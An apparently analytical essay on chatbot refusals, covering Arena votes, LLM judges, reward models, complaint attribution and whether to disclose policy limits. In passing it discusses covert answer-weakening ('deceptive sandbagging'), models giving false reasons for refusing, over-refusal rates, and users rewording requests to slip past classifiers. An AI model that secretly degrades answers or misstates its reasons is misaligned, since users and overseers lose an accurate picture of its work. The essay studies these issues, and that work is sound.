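On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous language models the same question and vote for the better answer or a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. It left out longer conversations, in which users might have clarified a request or tried to get round a refusal.

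Pasch sorted the answers by the reason for a limit and by whether the model refused. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because of safety, law or propriety, and in a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks information or a function. With a disclaimer, the model mentions either kind of limit but still attempts the task. To find examples, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then labelled 3,500 answers by hand. Pasch used most of these to train a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88 percent of the answers held back for testing, and Pasch then used it to label the whole collection.

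| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters disliked both kinds of refusal, especially ethical ones. After adjusting for the models, answer length and similarity to the question, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

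However, the two kinds of refusal came from different requests. Someone who asks for the current gold price may accept that a model without live data cannot give it, and the rival model may lack the data too, but someone who asks for a rude joke knows that a language model can write one.

The labels also describe the apparent reason for a refusal, which may not be the actual cause. One of Pasch's examples of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking a computer. The reply gives no reason, so the label depends on the question. Pasch counted replies that cited both ethics and inability as ethical. A false claim of inability would have been counted as a technical refusal.

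Arena voters also saw two answers side by side, which ordinary users do not. When one model refuses and the other answers, the voter has the consensus information in Kelley's rule and can see that some model was able to answer. The refusal may then look like a choice and annoy the voter more. A user who sees only the refusal might assume that no model could have helped. The 4 percent win rate may therefore exaggerate how much people dislike a refusal they see on its own.

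Kireyev points out that Pasch's study does not adjust for other causes of the voters' preferences. In Kireyev's own data, refusals by the model Koala-13b seemed to make users 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of their requests. People who sent risky requests tended to leave sooner whatever the model replied. The Arena votes are less exposed to this error, since both models answer the same question for the same voter.

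Some of the votes against refusals were probably deserved. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, flagged only 30 percent of the questions that drew ethical refusals. The rest often involved things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals won 11 percent of contests on flagged questions and 7 percent on the others. They lost 43 percent of contests on flagged questions, so voters often preferred an answer even when the request looked harmful.

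Each one-standard-deviation increase in the length of an ethical refusal raised its chance of winning by about 9 percentage points, while length had no clear effect for technical refusals. Longer refusals often include an explanation or an alternative, but Pasch measured only length.

### Language models as voters

Developers often use language models instead of people to rate answers because the models cost less. A follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to judge the same contests.

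| Voter | Ethical refusals won | Ethical refusals lost | Technical refusals won | Technical refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 51% | 16% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 27% | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 24% | 66% |

Ethical refusals won more than three times as often when either model judged the answers as when people did. This is partly because the models called fewer ties, which also raised the win rate of normal answers from 36 percent with people to 46 and 50 percent with the models. But a difference remained after Pasch adjusted for the rival answer. Ethical refusals lowered the chance of winning more than technical refusals did when people judged, but less when either model judged. The reductions for ethical and technical refusals were 32 and 20 percentage points with people, 23 and 29 with Llama, and 12 and 20 with GPT-4o.

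Pasch suspects that safety training taught the judges to value refusals that cite harm, but did not examine their training. Both judges are now old models, and newer ones may judge refusals differently. The disagreement could affect many refusals, since most models that Li and colleagues tested mainly gave ethical reasons for refusing.

The formula for reward models described earlier gives a rough estimate of how these votes would affect training. Leaving out ties, people voted against ethical refusals 51 times for every 8 votes in favour. A reward model that reproduced this average would score such refusals about 1.9 points below the competing answers (ln(51 ÷ 8)). With GPT-4o's votes, the gap would be only about 0.5 (ln(50 ÷ 31)).

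A real reward model also sees the request, so it could learn that refusing is sometimes right, but it would learn little of this from human votes. On the questions that OpenAI's tool flagged, the other answer would still score about 1.4 points higher than the refusal (ln(43 ÷ 11)).

### What six reward models preferred

Zheng and colleagues tested the preferences of five published reward models and of GPT-4o acting as a judge. They paired each request with all five response styles from their user study and had each model score the pairs. As in their test of chatbots, they varied the motive attached to each request.

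When the researchers added a harmful motive to a harmless-looking request, most of the reward models switched from ranking full and partial answers highest to ranking direct and explained refusals highest. The models' rankings varied more for requests that looked harmful from the start. QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked a full answer first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. A developer could therefore train quite different behaviour into a chatbot by choosing a different reward model.

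Reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among refusal styles, although the 480 people in the user study liked it best. When the motive was harmful, several models also gave the highest rank to direct refusal, which users liked least.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance. This is true if users' ratings are the standard, but a low score may reflect missing information that the users overlooked. In that case, retraining the reward model to match users' ratings would train it to favour answers that hide a rule. Every partial answer in the study hid its limit, so the test cannot show whether reward models give such answers low scores for the missing information or for the vagueness.

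### A thousand rated answers

Policy complaints can distort a developer's decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose users rate 1,000 answers. In 100 of them the model correctly refuses under a rule, and users mark down 80 of these. Another 90 are real failures, and users mark down 72. Nobody complains about the remaining 810. The developer receives 152 complaints, and 80 of them (53 percent) are about policy. If it treats all 152 as quality failures, its count will be more than twice the 72 that users reported.

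The developer wants fewer complaints and considers three changes. Assume that users don't complain about repaired answers or about forbidden help, and that they mark down 30 percent of partial answers that hide the limit.

| Change | Complaints about policy | Complaints about failures | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 72 | 152 | |
| Repair half of the failures | 80 | 36 | 116 | 24% |
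| Give forbidden help in half of the refused cases | 40 | 72 | 112 | 26% |
| Replace every refusal with a smooth partial answer | 30 | 72 | 102 | 33% |

Repairing real failures is the least effective of the three changes by this measure. Giving forbidden help does slightly better and hiding the rule does best, although neither repairs any failures. Training on the ratings favours whatever draws fewer complaints, so it can lead to these two changes without anyone at the company choosing them. Once partial answers replace refusals, users who still complain will probably say the answers are too vague. The developer may then mistake the effect of its own policy for a lack of skill in the model.

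Users sometimes reward a model for breaking its rules. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' written praise and complaints during conversations. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and a closer reading showed that users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. Some praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

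The same study suggests that policy complaints usually make up much less than 53 percent of all complaints. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5 percent of responses in one collection of conversations and less than 1 percent in another. Refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. If the example had 10 correct refusals instead of 100, with the same complaint rates, only 8 of 80 complaints (10 percent) would be about policy. The original figures fit a general chatbot less well than a product for a heavily restricted field, such as computer security.

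Liu and colleagues probably undercounted the effect of policy. They looked for groups of responses that resembled refusals, a method that would tend to miss vague partial answers. Kireyev's results also suggest that some users leave after a refusal, and those users write no complaint.

Continued use is also an unreliable sign of satisfaction. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users who seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, Kireyev found that 41 percent of the messages they sent next were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78 percent repeated or escalated the refused request. A product team that measured success by continued use could mistake this persistence for approval.

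### Asking users for a reason

A thumbs-down could come with a reason code, a short label that the user picks from a list. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 already collected feedback, often through thumbs and a list of preset reasons. Some of these reasons, such as "overactive refusal" and "being lazy", were hard to understand.

Frik and colleagues then tested a feedback form with 13 eBay users. Most liked the quick choice of reasons, but they doubted they could judge whether something broke the law or violated privacy. Users would have similar trouble with a code such as "a rule stopped it". The code would record their attribution, and a wrong one would look like a fact. With codes that describe symptoms, such as "it declined" or "it left out important information", users report only what they can see.

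Research on learning from such detail has had mixed results. Frik and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Jing Xu and others that compared simple ratings, written comments and multiple-choice reasons for a failure. Feedback on particular parts of a system worked better than feedback on its overall output, and a combination of types worked best. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite poor answers using real complaints as a guide, then trained on the rewrites. This helped with short test questions but not longer, more complex ones. They also found that training on praise and complaints without using their content can make a model worse. Neither study tested whether codes can separate policy from inability.

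### Joining ratings to safeguard logs

Developers often know more than their users about why an answer was weak. A company that records when a classifier blocks a request or sends it to another model can match those events to ratings. In the example, this could separate many of the 80 policy complaints from the 72 real failures without asking users.

Kireyev tested a similar method on public conversations, and a company could run it on its own logs. A language model labels the refusals for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The method does not measure how users rate an answer, and it cannot detect a hidden safeguard, because its labels come from the text. A developer's own records could show a hidden safeguard, but they would not show refusals that come from the model's training, because no separate program acts in those cases.

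Logs can also record the wrong cause. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models often refused correctly formatted requests by returning an "invalid request" error. The accompanying message mentioned a content risk, but a team that counted only error types would file these refusals as technical faults. Records also need to show which interface the user was using. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that the web versions of major chatbots consistently applied stricter moderation than their programming interfaces, so a test through the programming interface may fail to reproduce a refusal that web users complain about.

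A company that collected both reason codes and safeguard logs could measure misattribution directly. It could take the complaints in which users said the model lacked knowledge and count how many followed a block. No published study appears to have done this.

### Scoring helpfulness and policy separately

With two scores, a correct refusal can get a low mark for helpfulness and a high one for following policy. Developers have tried versions of this in training, as OpenAI did with safe completions. For harmless requests, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) computes the final reward by averaging a reward model's helpfulness score and a GPT-5-mini check for refusals. The check looks for direct refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", so a partial answer without such wording could pass it.

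A stricter definition would close that gap. The grading rules in *Refuse without Refusal* count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. Under those rules, replacing all 100 refusals in the example with vague partial answers would not reduce the number of refusals.

Separate scores are much less useful if a developer later merges them into one number. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test with 166 prompts in 32 categories that often lead to refusals. Refusals lower a model's score in most categories but raise it in three, including suicide and self-harm. The scoring takes account of policy, but a developer cannot tell from the single total whether a model gained points by answering ordinary requests or by refusing dangerous ones.

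These trials used training methods and benchmarks, not ratings from ordinary users. For a direct test, researchers could train two reward models on the same user ratings. For one, they would count every complaint as a quality failure. For the other, they would move complaints about correct refusals to a separate policy score. They could then compare how the resulting assistants handle forbidden requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary work. The developer would still need people to read the policy complaints, since some would come from users whose harmless requests were wrongly refused under the rule.

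## Should a system say that a limit is policy?

Complaints would be easier to sort if users knew, when they got an answer, that a rule had affected it. The programmer who wanted to know who wrote an abusive review might not have pressed thumbs-down if a line under the answer had mentioned a privacy rule. Whether companies should add such lines depends on how much the lines would reveal, what users would do with the information and what adding them would cost.

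### Levels of disclosure

Suppose a classifier catches the programmer's question about her training pipeline, and she gets a weaker answer than the model could have given. The company could tell her more or less about it:

| Level | What she might read | What she would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The answer alone | Whether anything limited it |
| That a limit applied | "A rule limited this answer." | Which subject set it off |
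| The category | "A rule on frontier AI development limited this answer." | Which part of her request was the problem |
| The specific rule | "We don't help build pretraining pipelines for large language models." | Whether her small ranking model counts |
| What to do next | "Report a mistake here, or continue with another model." | Little, if the advice works |

A company can offer a next step without explaining anything else. For example, its chatbot can send someone to a doctor without mentioning a rule.

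Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes notices that give some people more detail than others. App users learn which model answered but not which subject triggered the switch, while software that calls the model through the API receives its category. A firm's engineers can therefore learn more than its customers, who see only what the firm passes on. Firms can also opt in to automatic switching, and the switch then appears in the response. Some other Claude interfaces always switch automatically and add an event to the session's record each time.

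OpenAI has used several levels too. In October 2025 it was routing sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to particular models. OpenAI said in its *Model Release Notes* that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch. Its coding tool, Codex, tells users about a different kind of limit without being asked. When they have used 90 percent of their five-hour allowance, it offers them a smaller model, so they can choose whether to switch before they run out.

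A company can also disclose a limit outside the answer. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings and, by accident, at a third called Extended. It restored Extended on February 4 and explained the mistake in the release notes. A user who chose Extended in January and got a hasty answer could have learned the cause only from those notes, weeks later.

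### The argument for disclosure

The case for telling users about policy limits has four premises:

1. Users act on the cause they infer.
2. They often cannot infer it correctly.
3. A truthful signal improves their choices.
4. The improvement is worth more than the signal costs.

In the research on faulty products that Weiner cites, the remedy customers wanted depended on the cause they blamed, which supports the first premise. The evidence for chatbots is thinner, because Kireyev's logs record users leaving or repeating a request but not what they believed. A notice also wouldn't help some users, because they would do the same thing whatever the cause. For example, a person in a hurry might open a rival chatbot after any weak answer.

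Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbot users identify the right cause, but people with more information find it hard. Von Recum and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about why a model had refused. *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 people a few hours after a Reddit community had removed their posts, and about 37 percent did not understand the reason. Their problem was simpler than a chatbot user's, since they did not have to consider inability as a possible cause.

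The third premise holds only if the signal changes what the user does. Suppose the programmer gets a weak answer and can either add detail and try again or take the question to another company's model. The figures are invented:

| Cause | How likely it is | Success if she adds detail | Success if she switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Policy | 40% | 0% | 70% |

Without a signal, her best plan is to switch every time, which works in 40 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7). With a truthful signal, she can add detail when the cause is inability and switch when it is policy, which works in 58 percent (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7). If the signal gave the wrong cause one time in five, she would still succeed in about 49 percent of cases. If it were wrong more than about 39 percent of the time, she would do better to ignore it.

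The benefit also depends on how common policy limits are. If they caused only 5 percent of her weak answers, a perfect signal would raise her success rate from 47.5 to 51 percent. Notices therefore help most on subjects where policy limits are common.

However, a better choice for the user may be worse for other people. Someone planning a crime would learn from the same signal to stop rewording the request and look elsewhere. The company may not welcome the signal either, since the programmer in this example succeeds by going to a competitor.

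### Evidence from removed posts

The closest field evidence comes from content moderation, because social media platforms have long had to decide whether to explain their decisions. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts from communities that had explained only some of their removals. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed later, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. In the survey of 907 users, people who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

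These studies did not assign explanations at random. Moderators may explain more often to newcomers who seem willing to learn and might have improved anyway. The goals of explaining also differ between Reddit and chatbots. A Reddit user who has fewer posts removed has probably learned the community's rules, but a chatbot user who gets fewer refusals may have learned either to follow the rules or to get round them.

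Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a user's post generally has to give its reasons, including the rule it relied on, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is roughly spam. It does not cover the answers users get from a chatbot.

### When a true reason does not help

A true reason can still be unhelpful to the reader. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how well language models explain denied requests. In one case, a family applied for public housing in the United States. Its assets were above the limit and it owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. Gemma-4-12B explained only that the assets exceeded $100,000. A family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be denied again because of the home.

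Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the decision. Let each R be a smallest set of changeable facts that is enough to cause the denial, and let C be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. Then:

the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C shares at least one fact with every R

For the family, R₁ = {assets} and R₂ = {home}. The explanation fails because it cites C = {assets}, which shares no element with R₂.

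The test used 420 denials under seven sets of rules, which covered housing, food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations. Under six of the seven sets of rules, when several reasons applied, a single correct reason almost never gave the applicant a way forward. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent left the applicant denied.

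Language models read the explanations in this study. One model picked out the facts that each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Another model separately judged a sample of the explanations. No refused applicant took part, so the results show whether the advice could work but not whether people would understand it or act on it.

When several reasons applied, checking that the stated reason was correct did not show whether an explanation was useful. Arunkumar measured how well this check separates useful explanations from useless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the smaller open models, the check scored 0.93 when only one reason applied and 0.49 when several did. A strong model detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A company that checks only whether its notices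 are true could therefore miss the ones that lead people to try the wrong thing.

More capable models did better. The five from leading commercial developers gave workable explanations for 92 to 99 percent of denials with several reasons. But when a denial had four or more independent reasons, the rate fell below 80 percent in six of the nine runs that used these models or open models with reasoning switched on. Prompting for every rule that caused the denial helped all the open models that had room to improve.

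More than one thing can also limit a chatbot's answer. Suppose a classifier flags the programmer's question, and she has also forgotten to paste the script that contains the fault. A notice that a rule limited the answer would be true, but she might believe that only the rule had limited it. If she then reworded the question and got past the classifier, she might trust the new answer more because of that belief, even though the model still could not find the fault. A policy notice should therefore not imply that the model would otherwise have succeeded.

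Sometimes nothing the user can reasonably change will help. In the three benefit systems, 45 to 86 percent of denials with several reasons had no remedy the applicant could reasonably be expected to carry out. These figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not rates among real applicants. They still show why a next step can be as simple as "rewording this request will not help".

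### Objections to disclosure

The most serious drawback of disclosing a limit is the reason Anthropic gave for hiding its Fable 5 safeguard. People can probe a visible rule, so the company has to block more widely, and it wrongly blocks more requests from honest users.

Hiding a safeguard can do less damage than disclosing it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in a million requests, a hidden safeguard catches 300, of which 30 are harmless. To stop the same 270 harmful requests, a visible one has to catch 1,500, of which 1,230 are harmless. If only the harmless requests count, secrecy does less damage unless a covertly weakened answer harms an honest user more than 41 times as much as a visible fallback (1,230 ÷ 30). It might do that much harm if it spoils a test and she drops a good research idea as a result, but for most questions it would not.

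The comparison leaves out users whose requests never trigger the safeguard. Once people know that a company secretly weakens some answers, anyone working near the restricted subject has reason to doubt ordinary weak answers too. Those ordinary weak answers could easily outnumber the 30 harmless requests that trigger the hidden safeguard.

Visible safeguards can also be hard to break. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers trigger a visible fallback, and after tests by its own staff and outsiders, Anthropic judged that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". To launch sooner, the company put robustness and coverage ahead of precision, which led to more false alarms. Some of those were temporary, as the later cut in biology fallbacks showed.

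A safeguard that secretly weakens answers is easier for a rival laboratory to detect than for an ordinary customer. If the safeguard cut the success rate on a kind of task from 80 to 40 percent, about 23 attempts with it active and 23 comparable attempts without it would have an 80 percent chance of revealing the drop. A laboratory can easily run that many attempts, but an honest customer with one question cannot. The laboratory would still have to find a fair comparison, and it would need many more attempts to detect a smaller drop.

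A notice also helps an attacker more when it is more detailed. Naming a broad category reveals less about where the boundary lies than stating the precise rule, especially if the company has already published its categories. The risk from probing is therefore a better argument against naming the exact rule than against saying that a rule applied.

#### Reasons that hurt

A stated reason can also insult the reader. Tang and colleagues interviewed a man who felt that a standard medical disclaimer treated him like a child. Similarly, a notice about weapons could make a chemistry student feel accused. This risk makes it tempting to soften the message with a falsehood. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* opens with a parent who refused a toddler more raisins by saying there were none left, when the real reason was that the child had eaten enough.

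Companies can make a refusal less insulting without lying by stating the rule and not guessing at the user's motives, as in "We restrict this subject for everyone." In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people were more satisfied with refusals that gave a reason than with bare refusals, so explanations do not seem to offend most readers. The experiment did not compare reasons that accuse the user with neutral ones.

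#### Confidential rules

Some rules are legitimately secret. A bank that explained which patterns trigger its fraud checks would help fraudsters. But the bank can still say that it will not discuss those patterns, because keeping a rule's content secret rarely requires hiding that the rule exists.

There are exceptions. If a law firm's assistant answers questions about every merger except one between two particular companies, its refusal suggests that a deal is under way. The firm could avoid this by having the assistant decline all questions about possible mergers. The firm could then be open about the rule, though the assistant would also refuse some of its clients' harmless questions.

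#### Limits the model cannot explain

A model often doesn't know why it was limited, particularly when a separate program imposed the limit. This is a reason not to ask the model for an explanation, but the system can still disclose the limit, because the program that blocked the request can supply the notice. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the API returns a category. Trained refusals are harder to disclose, because no separate program records them and models sometimes give false reasons for declining.

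The evidence so far best supports a short notice that a limit applied, naming its broad category where that is safe. This would be enough to help the programmer decide what to do, and it would give an attacker less information than the exact rule. The benefit of more detail depends on the subject and on whether the user can do anything about the limit.

### What developers' own rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that set out how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, dated January 2026, if Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it falls short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). The constitution defines such sandbagging as deliberately giving a lower-quality answer while implying that Claude can do no better.

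The constitution is less strict about giving reasons. Claude "does not need to share its reasons for declining" if it judges silence prudent, but it should be open about the fact that it is not helping. In terms of the levels above, Anthropic requires Claude to disclose that a limit applied and lets it judge whether to say more. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* says that being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

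OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and describes it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* as a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that deliberately gave a poor answer and presented it as its best would break that principle by being untruthful about what it was doing. The principle alone does not settle how much the model has to volunteer about its reasons.

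The "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include the commitment that "People should have transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior." OpenAI meets this commitment mainly by publishing the Spec, and promises further transparency when it significantly changes its models' behaviour, for example because of a local law. The commitment therefore concerns the rules in general more than any particular answer. It covers OpenAI's own consumer products, and OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow it but does not require them to. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the Spec with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red-line principles unchanged.

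In the 2025 version of the Spec, which the October 2026 version has replaced, OpenAI was more explicit about inability than about policy in its guidance on conflicting instructions. A model was supposed to say when it could not carry out an instruction, but typically to ignore an instruction that a higher-ranking rule overrode. Other changes dealt with limits more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI moved the Spec to safe completions, which it expected to make responses around safety boundaries more transparent. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

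| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model refuse openly? | Yes | It must be truthful about what it does |
| May it withhold reasons? | Yes, if it judges that prudent | OpenAI commits to openness about important rules and reasons, mainly through the Spec |
| May it secretly give a weaker answer? | No, the constitution calls this deceptive | The honesty principle counts against it |

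Both documents describe goals that models do not always meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target. The documents also guide the model, not every program around it. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5 acted on requests or on the model from outside, so Claude could have followed its constitution while users got the kind of answer that the constitution calls deceptive. A rule for the model does not protect users from such answers unless the company applies the same standard to its own safeguards.

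### Hard cases

#### Partial answers

Partial compliance is difficult because users like it and often don't notice what it leaves out. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should make the gap clear. But every answer leaves something out, and a short reply to a broad question is not deceptive. A reasonable test is whether the model would have included the missing part without the rule. For example, an overview of fire-lighting needs a notice if it leaves out a step because of a safety rule, but not if it leaves out that step to save space.

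A notice that an answer has been limited can itself reveal sensitive information. If a chatbot summarised how a dangerous substance is made and named the step it had left out, a careful reader would learn which step matters most. The chatbot could instead say that it left out some practical details for safety reasons. The user would then know that the answer was incomplete and could judge the model's knowledge more fairly.

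During a long task, a user may never see a notice that appears halfway through the log. If an assistant works for three hours on the programmer's website and a rule limits one part of the code, the notice would be more useful next to that code and in the final summary.

#### Confidential operator instructions

An airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather may have a good reason to keep that instruction private. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It could say, "I can't discuss the weather in this service." The words "in this service" also suggest that the limit applies only there and that a general chatbot might help.

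Telling users who set the limit matters for competition too. OpenAI gave businesses wide freedom in the 2025 Spec, trusting that "those who impose overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive". That can happen only if users know who imposed the restriction. A traveller who thinks the model knows nothing about storms, or that OpenAI banned the subject, will blame the technology or OpenAI instead of complaining to the airline that set the limit.

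OpenAI's other safeguard is that people can always use OpenAI's own products, which are more transparent. This helps a customer who suspects the limit applies only to the product they are using, but not one who assumes the weak answer is the best the model can do.

#### Limits with an uncertain cause

Sometimes even the company does not know why an answer is weak. A refusal that the model learned in training can look like inability, and a request can both break a rule and be beyond the model's ability. ChatGPT can also lose the earlier part of a very long conversation without the user realising it. If a programmer shared code in that part, the answer may be weak because the model no longer has the code, and a notice that blamed a rule would be false.

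Companies can avoid guessing why an answer is weak by reporting events the system can record, such as "A classifier flagged this request, and Opus 4.8 answered it." Saying "The answer is weak because of our policy" could be wrong, since the substitute model might have given a good answer or the original model might have given a bad one. When a model declines and no other part of the system has intervened, the company could say that the model declined and that no separate filter was involved.

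Users will also draw conclusions when no notice appears. Return to the example in which policy causes 40 percent of the programmer's weak answers and inability causes the rest. If a notice appears in 90 percent of the policy cases and never in the others, the chance that policy was responsible when she sees no notice is

(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.06

so she can reasonably blame inability. If notices cover only classifiers, and trained habits cause half of the policy cases, the chance is 25 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.8). She would need to know how much the notices cover before she could treat silence as a sign that the model had done its best.
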